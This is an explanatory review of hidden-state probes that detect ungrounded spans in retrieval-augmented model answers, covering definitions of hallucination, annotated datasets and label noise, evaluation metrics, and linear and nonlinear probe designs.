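# Hidden-state probes for ungrounded spans in retrieval-augmented answers

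## What does it mean for a span to be ungrounded, and what is a hidden-state probe?

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes inside its layers. Since about 2023, researchers have trained such probes to find the places where a model's answer departs from the documents in its prompt. Their interest is largely practical. A company that uses a model to answer questions from its own files wants to know whether the files support an answer before a customer sees it, and using a probe takes little more computation than running the text through a model once.

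Most of these systems do retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name for a system with two parts. A retriever turns the question and every passage in a document store into vectors, and picks the passages whose vectors best match the question's. In that paper, the store was Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A language model then writes the answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the question, the retrieved text and the pieces already written. Later authors use the term more loosely. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any answer that a model writes from a supplied context, so summarizing a news article counts even without retrieval.

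A retrieval-augmented model also draws on what it learned in training, so its answer doesn't have to come from the retrieved documents. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, and they listed this among its advantages. A law firm that wants to trace every sentence to a file would probably count those same answers as failures.

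### Supported by the documents, or true

An ungrounded span is a stretch of an answer that the supplied documents neither state nor imply. Researchers usually call it a hallucination, and they call an answer that contains one unfaithful. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from a news article in which forecasters had lowered their prediction to 13 to 19 named storms, "including six to nine hurricanes". Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, summarized the article and wrote "including six to 11 hurricanes". The sentence is fluent, and its topic and number of storms are correct. Annotators had to mark the smallest stretch whose correction would repair the answer, which here is the number 11.

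Their other example uses a line about a man named Deckard, who can now buy his wife, Iran, an authentic Nubian goat. "Deckard can now purchase an animal for his wife" is grounded because the line implies it. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" conflicts with the source, where Iran is the wife's name and not a country. "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is true, as they note, but ungrounded because the line doesn't state or imply it. A summary can also be grounded but false if it repeats a mistake in the article.

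The hurricane count and the goat in Iran are contradicting spans, also called intrinsic hallucinations. The sentence about the breed is an unsupported span, or extrinsic hallucination, because the documents neither entail it nor rule it out. CH-Wang and colleagues take this division from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) instead defines a span as intrinsic when it misuses material from the document. One of its examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article mentions him but does not confirm that he ever held the office. That span would be unsupported under the 2022 definition, so counts of the two kinds are not comparable between papers that use different definitions.

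Researchers disagree about whether to flag a statement that is true but unsupported by the source. Maynez and colleagues defend background knowledge in summaries as long as it is correct and improves the summary. For one of their articles, the journalist who wrote the reference summary had added the year of an election, 2016, which the article did not give. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) are stricter in *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 annotated answers. They count a local officer's name as a hallucination if the source does not contain it, even if the name may be right. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their training data is out of date, and that RAG applications usually instruct the model to keep to the references. They also tag these possibly true spans separately, so that a user with a looser standard can exclude them.

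There is a good case for the strict definition. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a faithfulness metric that penalizes only contradictions. Answers written with retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while those written without documents scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict.

In practice, unsupported content has often also been false. Maynez and colleagues had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 news articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The systems that wrote those summaries are now very old, and the share may differ for current models. Still, on material like that, a detector of falsehood would have given much the same results as a detector of missing support.

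Matching words against the source is not enough to tell whether a span is grounded. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the source passages recommend having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and add that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures, which is ungrounded even though both numbers appear in the source.

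### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision as

$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$

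where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, and $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$ are what the layer's two sublayers add to it. The running sum that passes up through the layers goes by the name of the residual stream. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes, there are 32 layers and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

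The attention sublayer supplies $a_i^l$. It compares token $i$ with itself and every earlier token, turns the matches into weights, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward sublayer supplies $f_i^l$ and transforms each token's vector separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. It moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, because attention at a given position uses only the states at that position and earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

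This is why the hidden state of an answer token can carry information about the documents. The article comes before the summary in the prompt, so when the model processes the token "11", attention can add information from the article's "nine", perhaps hundreds of tokens back, to the vector at "11". That vector may then contain information about both numbers, and a later layer may compute something from the mismatch. The architecture makes this possible but does not guarantee that any given model does it.

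Because information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, the article's hidden states are the same whichever summary follows, so they can't help tell a good summary from a bad one. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) discards them for this reason and keeps only the states at the answer's tokens.

The choice of answer token is less obvious. The model generated "11" from the hidden states at the token before it. Those states cannot contain the fact that "11" came next, but they might contain some sign that the model was about to make a mistake. The first token of the ungrounded span, here "11", is called the onset token, and its state is the first that includes the wrong number. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the sign could also come later, once the model has processed a few more tokens of its mistake.

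### Probes, generators and observers

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A researcher runs text through a trained model, collects the vectors it produces, and trains a second, much smaller classifier to predict a label from those vectors. Early studies predicted grammatical properties such as part of speech. For ungrounded spans, each token's label might be 1 for "11" and 0 for every other word in the hurricane sentence. People or other models supply these labels.

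Most of the probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, sums the results, and converts the sum into a probability. It can therefore detect a distinction only if the distinction already lies along some direction in the space of hidden states. A larger classifier could compute a distinction that the hidden state doesn't represent directly. Rathmayr and colleagues chose a linear probe to avoid confusing what the hidden state already represents with what the classifier computes.

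The language model is frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights. If the model's weights also changed, training could add the distinction between grounded and ungrounded spans to the hidden states, and a good score would not show whether it was there beforehand. Freezing the model also saves compute, because the hidden states need to be computed only once, and it lets the same model continue its ordinary work.

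To get the hidden states for an answer that already exists, researchers use forced decoding, also called teacher forcing. They run the prompt and the full answer through the model as fixed text, instead of having the model generate the answer one token at a time. Because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, running the same text through the model that generated the answer reproduces the original states, apart from small numerical differences.

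Forced decoding works equally well on text that the model did not write, so a probe can use the hidden states of either the generator, which is the model that wrote the answer, or an observer, which is a different model that reads it. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) named the second arrangement the observer paradigm in *A Single Direction of Truth*. In their setup, a frozen model processes a source passage followed by a candidate continuation, and a linear probe classifies the hidden state at the final full stop. CH-Wang and colleagues had already used observers in 2023, when they ran the answers of Llama-2-13B through the 7B and 70B versions and trained probes on those models. Rathmayr and colleagues overlooked both studies when they wrote, a year after O'Neill and colleagues, that they knew of no earlier probe on a separate model.

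Probing a generator requires access to its internals. A company that buys answers through a commercial interface lacks that access, but it can run an open observer model over the text. The choice between generator and observer also affects how to interpret the results. If a probe on an observer's hidden states detects that "11" is ungrounded, it shows that this information is present when a model reads the sentence, but the generator's hidden states may not have contained it when the number was written.

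### How to read the scores

A detector scores each item, which may be a token, a sentence or a whole answer, and flags those that score above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are ungrounded. Recall is the share of ungrounded items that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

All three depend on the threshold, and precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of items that are ungrounded. For example, a detector that catches 80% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones has a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.84 if half of all answers are ungrounded. If only 10% are ungrounded, its precision drops to 0.47 and its F1 to 0.59. Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar drop in one of their probes, which had an F1 of 0.763 on a test set with 34.9% ungrounded answers, but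 about 0.40 on answers from the two generators whose ungrounded rate was near 10%.

A high base rate inflates F1 in the same way. In CH-Wang and colleagues' dialogue data, 70% of the responses contain an ungrounded span, and random guessing with a biased coin tuned for F1 scores 0.79. On their news summaries, where the rate is 28%, random guessing scores 0.43.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random ungrounded item higher than a random grounded one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but can hide many false alarms when ungrounded items are rare. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, takes those false alarms into account. Its chance level equals the base rate, so a PR-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance if half the items are ungrounded,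 but very good if only 2% are.

### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe scores well on answers it has not seen, the label is predictable from the activations, but the model may not represent groundedness, because the probe could be detecting something else that accompanies the label. For example, the sentence about the Nubian goat reads like an encyclopedia entry in the middle of a story, so a probe could flag it for its style without using the passage about Deckard. Llama's prediction after "six to" may have been uncertain, in which case a probe for uncertainty would also flag "11". A probe for factual error might flag the hurricane count too, but it should not flag the goat sentence, which is true.

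Belinkov stresses that a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property, because the probe is trained separately from the model. He cites experiments in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. To show that a model uses a property, an experimenter has to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

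Researchers in this area often claim more than that. CH-Wang and colleagues ask in their title whether models know that they are making things up, and answer yes in a footnote to their conclusion. But their probes transferred poorly between tasks, and they concede that each probe may have fitted quirks of its own dataset and that there may be no consistent signal of hallucination.

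## Where do the labels come from, and how far can they be trusted?

A probe learns to reproduce its labels, including the habits and mistakes of whoever made them. If one set of annotators accepts "high prices" as a fair reading of "more than £30" and another does not, probes trained on their labels will learn different definitions of "ungrounded". The main datasets differ in who labeled them, how much text each label covers, and which inferences the labeling rules allow.

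### Spans marked by people

CH-Wang and colleagues collected answers from Llama-2-13B on three tasks: summarizing news articles, replying in a conversation using one supplied sentence of knowledge, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. To get plenty of both grounded and ungrounded answers, they sampled each token from the two most likely candidates and adjusted the number of worked examples in the prompt. The share of ungrounded answers in their data is therefore a poor estimate of the share in ordinary use.

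Seventeen annotators did a pilot round, and the researchers rewrote the guidelines after studying where the annotators disagreed. Three annotators then marked the minimal ungrounded spans in every answer. A token counts as ungrounded if at least two of the three included it in a span.

| Task | Organic answers | Share with an ungrounded span | Fleiss' kappa | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
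| News summaries | 4,684 | 28% | 0.39 | 1,778 |
| Dialogue replies | 924 | 70% | 0.50 | 2,846 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 4,998 | 54% | 0.55 | 9,950 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$\kappa = \dfrac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$

Here $P$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The values in the table measure agreement only on whether an answer contains any ungrounded span, not on where the span is. If individual annotators flagged summaries at about the final rate of 28%, chance agreement would be 0.28² + 0.72², or about 0.60, and a kappa of 0.39 would mean that about 75% of pairs agreed.

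The vote resolves disagreements over span boundaries, but it can also discard an error. If all three annotators find fault with an answer but each marks different words, no token gets two votes and the answer enters the dataset labeled as grounded.

In each synthetic set, half the answers are ungrounded. For news summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues used BUMP, an existing dataset in which people had edited reference summaries to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, they left the human-written answer alone and changed the source. For example, a reply calling Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century became ungrounded when they altered the source sentence to call him one of the "least well-known musicians". The grounded and ungrounded answers in these two tasks therefore come from the same pool of human writing, so a probe cannot separate them by wording alone. A probe might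 be able to do so in BUMP, because the edits are in the answers.

RAGTruth is larger and contains only naturally occurring errors. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six models, which produced 17,790 answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2, all from 2023, so the errors come from systems several generations old. The tasks were answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, writing an overview of a business from its Yelp data, and summarizing news. Two annotators marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. Overall, 43% of the answers contained an ungrounded span. The rate was 69% for the business overviews and about 30% for the other tasks.

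The annotators also sorted the spans into four types:

- *Evident conflict.* An article says that most of the injured people sent to Kathmandu went by road, and the answer says that a team airlifted them.
- *Subtle conflict.* A summary of trademark law replaces "disparaging" with "disqualified".
- *Evident baseless information.* The data on a restaurant list takeout, and the overview adds delivery.
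- *Subtle baseless information.* A recipe says to stir in onions, and the answer says "cooked onions".

The two conflict types correspond to contradicting spans and the two baseless types to unsupported ones. Many readers would let the cooked onions pass.

Niu and colleagues report that their two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Unlike kappa, these percentages include agreement by chance. With 43% of answers flagged, the answer-level figure would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83, well above any kappa in CH-Wang and colleagues' data. The two teams annotated different answers under different guidelines, so the gap does not show that one team was more careful. The figure for spans also depends on how closely two spans have to match to count as the same.

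### Labels made by a language model

Human annotation is slow, and neither of these datasets controls for what the model learned in training. If a model adds a fact that the documents lack, it may have remembered the fact or made it up. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) rules out remembering by using facts too new for the model to have seen.

The questions are based on sentences from English Wikipedia articles created after February 22, 2024. Each sentence had at least one reference, and every date attached to its references was also after that day. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence and copied out the words that answer it. Each question went into two prompts, an answerable one that included the Wikipedia passage with the answer and an unanswerable one that contained only text from unrelated articles. Versions of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, both released in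 2023, wrote the answers.

The date rule works only for models trained before the cut-off. A newer observer may well have been trained on these articles, so someone who probes a current model on HalluRAG can't assume that its training data excluded them.

GPT-4o also labeled the sentences one at a time. It compared each sentence with the full answer, the Wikipedia passage and the quoted words, then answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the sentence conflicts with the passage, whether the passage supports it, whether it contains factual information, and whether it fails to give a clear answer. A fixed table converts each combination of yes and no into a label. Of 21,556 sentences, 19,731 received a valid label.

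Two entries in that table affect what a probe can learn. The first is a sentence that declines to answer, with no conflict and no factual content, which is labeled grounded if the question was unanswerable and hallucinated if it was answerable. Saying "I cannot find this in the context" when the context has the answer is a mistake, but a different one from inventing a name. The second is a lucky guess, where the model gives a clear factual answer to an unanswerable question and the passage supports it. Ridder and Schilling discard such sentences as impossible cases because the model never saw the passage. HalluRAG therefore leaves out statements that are true but unsupported, on which a detector of falsehood and a detector of missing support would disagree.

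To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers compared them with human labels for 274 sentences. The two agreed on 97.8%, and the researchers considered the remaining six sentences debatable. GPT-4o's task was easier than that of the RAGTruth annotators because its input included the right passage and the answer. Most of the sentences it labeled are short replies to a single factual question, so the result may not hold for long summaries.

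PsiloQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset by Rykov and colleagues (2025), has machine-made labels for individual spans. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that the English part contains about 7,000 answers from 11 models and that 53% of its tokens are ungrounded, compared with 5.6% in RAGTruth. PR-AUC scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

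When a single model labels all the data, there is no disagreement between annotators to measure. The model's consistent errors appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe that learns to reproduce them gets a higher test score.

### From characters to tokens

RAGTruth records a span by the positions of its first and last characters, but a probe needs a label for each token. If a span boundary falls inside a token, someone has to decide whether that token counts as part of the span.

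Itkin works with whole words and labels a word ungrounded if more than 50% of its characters lie inside a marked span. Suppose a restaurant offers only takeout, the answer says "takeout/delivery", and the annotator marks "delivery". The marked part is exactly half of the word's 16 characters, so this rule labels the word grounded and the error disappears from the data. A rule that accepts any overlap would label the whole word ungrounded, including the correct part. A tokenizer that splits the word at the slash would avoid the problem.

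Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's token, while annotators usually start marking after the space. If a span begins with the word "a", only one of that token's two characters is inside the span. The more-than-half rule would then label the token grounded and shift the span's onset to the next token.

*Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) converts RAGTruth's labels to the tokens of the observer, the model that reads the answers, so that long words don't count more than short ones. Its detector uses attention weights, but a probe on hidden states needs the same conversion. The paper's two observers, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, split text differently, so the same answer can have a different number of labels for each. Token-level scores from the two observers are therefore averages over slightly different sets of tokens.

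One of their examples shows that a boundary error can matter little. A summary says that national parks offer free admission "on April 18-19 and 25-26", but the article mentions only one free weekend. The annotators' span starts at "on" and the detector's starts at "April". Token-level recall counts this as a miss, though a user would see the right dates highlighted. CH-Wang and colleagues' rule of minimal spans would exclude "on" from the span.

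### How long the spans are

After converting RAGTruth to word labels, Itkin found 13,277 runs of ungrounded words. Niu and colleagues had counted 14,289 spans in the same answers. The conversion probably explains the difference, because it merges spans that touch and drops those that cover too little of a word. The median run is 5 words long and the mean is 9.4. Single words make up 10.5% of the runs, and 9.2% are longer than 20 words.

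The probability that a word is ungrounded is 0.902 if the previous word is ungrounded and 0.006 if it is grounded. These figures are for whole words. The first probability should be higher between a model's tokens, since the pieces of a long word usually share a label.

Itkin takes this persistence as a sign that errors lead to more errors, because a model that has written something false goes on to write text that fits it. That may happen, but the statistic is weak evidence for it, because a single ungrounded claim can take several words. For example, one ungrounded span in RAGTruth gives the time of a happy hour as "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", which is seven words long.

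The annotators' habits also affect the length of the marked spans. In the answer about ultrasounds, the RAGTruth annotators marked eleven words, "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Someone looking for the smallest correction could have marked only the two numbers, and the median length would be lower if everyone had worked that way.

Persistence also reduces the independent evidence in a dataset. In RAGTruth, 5.6% of the 2.3 million words are ungrounded, or nearly 130,000 words, but these come from about 13,000 runs. The words within a run share a topic, a sentence and usually a cause, so a confidence interval that treats every word as a separate observation will be much too narrow.

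### What label noise does to a probe

Some label errors are close to random, such as a slip of the mouse or a span that one annotator ends a word early. CH-Wang and colleagues show a restaurant description in which one annotator marked "high rated" and another only "high". With enough data, a probe can average over such differences, but its measured score still drops. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the tokens labeled ungrounded are really grounded, that a share $\beta$ of those labeled grounded are really ungrounded, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will then appear to have

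$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,(A - \tfrac{1}{2})$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.01, a perfect detector scores 0.895. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 is plausible because the median run is five words long, and two of those words are at a boundary.

Errors that follow a rule are more serious, because the probe can learn the rule. Under CH-Wang and colleagues' guidelines, a restaurant with a "low" customer rating must not become one rated "1 out of 5", and "more than £30" does not justify "high prices". Another team could reasonably allow both. In the dialogue task, annotators ignore an opinion such as "yea it is pretty hard" if the rest of the reply uses the supplied knowledge, but mark it as ungrounded if it is the whole reply. The same words can therefore get opposite labels, and the length of the reply helps predict which label they get.

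RAGTruth has a comparable rule for missing data. Some fields in the Yelp records are empty, and models often treat an empty field as a "no". Niu and colleagues count this as ungrounded and tag the spans, which make up 11.5% of the total and 59% in GPT-4's business overviews. On those overviews, a probe could score well by learning how the model writes about empty fields, so a high score would be weak evidence that it detects invented facts.

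Niu and colleagues also tag spans that may be true but lack support. These account for 13.5% of all spans and 29% of those in the question-answering task. The labels are correct under the strict definition, but they act like noise for a probe that detects factual error or the model's uncertainty, because the model may have been both right and confident. Scoring a probe with and without these spans would be an easy way to test what it detects.

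### When the probe beats the expert

CH-Wang and colleagues also asked another professional annotator to judge their test answers. The annotator had studied the training labels and done a practice round with feedback, but had a lower answer-level F1 than the best probe on all three tasks. On news summaries, the annotator's F1 was 0.55, not far above the 0.43 for guessing.

The F1 scores don't establish that the probe finds errors better than a person does. The researchers suggest that the expert, who had to check each summary against a long article, may have missed some errors. But the three original annotators read the same long articles, and their kappa was lowest on this task. The expert could also have caught errors that the annotators overlooked, which would count as false alarms in the expert's F1.

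The comparison also favors the probe because it was trained on roughly 3,300 labeled summaries, enough to learn how readily this group of annotators flags a doubtful phrase, while a single outsider has to guess. The result therefore shows that the probe predicts the group's labels better than one other annotator could. To find out whether it is also better at finding ungrounded content, someone would have to recheck the answers on which the expert and the labels disagree. CH-Wang and colleagues do not report such a check.

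### Where in the span the signal should appear

Annotators read the finished answer before they mark the wrong words, so a word's label can depend on later text that the model had not yet processed when it reached that word.

In the ultrasound answer, the source supports "schedule the appointment between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy", because it recommends those weeks for the scan itself. The sentence becomes ungrounded only at "for the best pictures". But the annotated span starts at "between", so seven supported words are labeled "ungrounded".

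A low score on those seven words is correct given the text, but it counts as an error under the labels. A high score must be based on something other than what those words say. If the probe uses the generator's hidden states, the score could reflect information about how the sentence was going to end. An observer did not choose the words, so a high score from its hidden states more likely reflects a general pattern, such as numbers and dates often being wrong.

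The hidden state may also change before the words marked as ungrounded. When an overview says "takeout and delivery" of a restaurant that lists only takeout, the error is in "delivery", but the model was already going to name a second service when it wrote "and", which is labeled "grounded".

A late signal causes the opposite problem. If the mismatch appears in the hidden states only one word after the error, a probe that detects it will miss every single-word span and falsely flag the next word.

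The signal seems to be uneven within a span, at least when measured as uncertainty. Itkin ran the RAGTruth answers through TinyLlama, a small observer model, and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many continuations. Across 1,136 spans of three or more words, average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the first word. Itkin also cites Snel and Oh (2025), who found that entropy identified the first token of a span with an AUROC near 0.8 but was close to chance on later tokens.

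A probe trained on token labels treats all the tokens in a span as equally good examples, but ungrounded spans average 9.4 words, so only about one ungrounded word in nine is the first in its span. Hidden states may not behave like entropy, but if their signal is strongest at the first word, most of the positive training examples contain little of it, and an average over all tokens will understate how well a probe can detect the start of an error.

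## How is a probe built, trained and scored?

Once the answers have labels, a researcher has to decide which hidden states to collect, how to turn them into a score, and which scores to flag. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that makes each of these decisions a separate setting, so a researcher can change, for example, which tokens the probe uses without changing the rest.

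### Collecting the hidden states

Rathmayr and colleagues give their observer the retrieved passages, the question, and then the word "Response:" followed by the answer. If this input exceeds 4,096 tokens, they cut the excess from the end. The longest RAGTruth test input is about two-thirds of that length, so no test answer was affected. In an input over the limit, the cut would remove the answer's tokens, which are the only ones the probe uses, before any of the documents.

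The setup has to be the same in training and in use. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the observer at a different numerical precision than in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

At each layer, a probe can use what the attention or feed-forward sublayer adds, or the running sum. CH-Wang and colleagues train one probe per sublayer, or 80 for the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B, and choose the best one on a validation set. Rathmayr and colleagues use one middle layer. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, join the vectors from five attention and five feed-forward sublayers into one long vector per token. The section after next covers how much the layer matters.

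### Scoring one token

The linear token probe computes

$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ contains the learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), and training had produced the weights (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) and $b = -1$. The weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.3, and adding $b$ gives 1.3. The sigmoid of 1.3 is 0.79, so the probe would flag this token at a threshold of 0.5.

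CH-Wang and colleagues also tried an attention-pooling probe, which uses every answer token up to the current one:

$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\,\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \dfrac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{i}\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_k)}$

The learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ is the same at every position, so each token has a fixed importance, $\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_j)$, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i$ is a running average weighted by importance. This makes it hard for the probe to tell where a span ends. If token 5 has an importance of 10 and every other token has an importance of 1, token 5 still supplies 10/19 of the average at token 10, even if the error ended before token 6.

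Their third design, the ensemble, combines the probes from all the sublayers:

$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l,m} \beta_{l,m}\, p_{l,m}(y_i = 1)\Big)$

$l$ is the layer and $m$ is either attention or feed-forward. The individual probes are trained first, then frozen while only the weights $\beta_{l,m}$ are learned.

### Scoring a whole answer

An answer-level probe has to reduce many hidden states to one score. It can do this by using the hidden state at a single position. The linear baseline in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses either a position before the answer begins, where it can only estimate the risk of an error, or the answer's second-to-last token.

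Rathmayr and colleagues instead average over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_i$

They then apply three steps:

1. *Z-scoring.* They subtract the training-set mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ from $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and divide each number by its training-set standard deviation, which gives $\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{S}^{-1}(\bar{\mathbf{h}} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$, where $\mathbf{S}$ is a diagonal matrix of the standard deviations. Without this step, the penalty on large weights would constrain some numbers much more than others just because of their scale.
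2. *Projection.* Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training answers vary most. They keep the leading 512, so that $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$.
3. *Logistic regression.* The score is $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$.

Before the sigmoid, every step only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the three steps collapse into one. Substituting each into the next gives

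$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = \tilde{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} + \tilde{b}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{S}^{-1}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{w}, \qquad \tilde{b} = b - \tilde{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$

Once trained, the probe computes one dot product, which takes under half a millisecond. The projection matters only during training, where it helps limit overfitting by reducing the number of free parameters from as many as 5,121 to 513.

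The answer's score before the sigmoid, $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} + \tilde{b}$, equals the mean of the token scores $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + \tilde{b}$. If one wrong number in a 100-token answer raises its own token's score by 5, the answer's score rises by only 0.05. A short error can still have a larger effect if it also changes the hidden states of later tokens.

Using the highest token score as the answer's score avoids this dilution. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) does this with its token probe. But a single false alarm is then enough to flag an answer. If each token in a grounded 100-token answer had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of such answers would contain at least one. Real token scores are correlated, so the actual figure would be lower.

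### Nonlinear probes

A multilayer perceptron puts one or more layers of simple units between the hidden state and the score. With a single such layer, it computes

$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{b}_1) + b_2\big)$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different units could learn to detect different types of error.

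The extra layer could also let the probe make a comparison that the language model hasn't made. Suppose the hidden state at "11" in the hurricane summary had one number for the answer's count, $a = 11$, and another for the article's count, $d = 9$. A linear probe can't detect whether they differ. The point (10, 10) lies halfway between (11, 9) and (9, 11), so its score before the sigmoid is the average of theirs and can't be lower than both. A perceptron with two units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - d) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d - a)$, which is 2 for both mismatches and 0 when the counts agree.

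Parchiev and colleagues average the hidden states and pass them to CatBoost, a nonlinear classifier that combines many small decision trees. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) attaches a three-layer perceptron to a middle layer, but also trains small adapters inside the language model. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.896 for separating ungrounded from grounded tokens by their middle-layer states. The result is useful for building a detector, but the higher figure describes the altered model, not the original.

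Furumai and colleagues keep the model frozen and change the perceptron's input. They run the same answer through an observer twice, once with the documents and once without, and subtract:

$\Delta\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{ref}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{no-ref}}$

They expect the documents to change the hidden states of grounded tokens more, or more coherently, than those of ungrounded tokens. But a grounded token may depend on the documents only through an earlier sentence of the answer, and its own change could then be small. They therefore compute a second vector,

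$\mathbf{c}_i = \Delta\mathbf{h}_i - \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}^{\text{ref}}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}_j$

where $\alpha_{ij}^{\text{ref}}$ is the observer's attention from token $i$ to the earlier answer token $j$. The perceptron receives both vectors. This roughly doubles the cost, since the observer has to run twice.

### Tagging the start and the rest of a span

The probes described so far give each token a yes or a no. Gupta and Buscaldi use three tags: B for the first token of a span, I for any later token inside it, and O for every token outside. In "six to 11 hurricanes", "11" gets B and the other words get O. The tags can separate two spans that touch, because the second starts with its own B.

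The probe starts as a five-layer perceptron that tags each token separately. The perceptron is then frozen and its last layers are removed, and the remaining layers compress each token's joined vector to 64 numbers. These go into a BiLSTM, a pair of small recurrent networks that carry a running memory through the answer, one from left to right and the other from right to left. The BiLSTM produces a score $e_t(z)$ for each tag $z$ at each token $t$.

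Choosing the best tag at each token separately can produce an impossible sequence, such as an I straight after an O. A conditional random field, or CRF, avoids this by scoring the whole sequence of tags:

$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \dfrac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t(z_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{z_{t-1},z_t}\Big)$

$A$ is a table of learned scores for moving from one tag to the next, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all sequences add up to 1. Since an I never follows an O in the training data, training makes the O-to-I entry of $A$ strongly negative.

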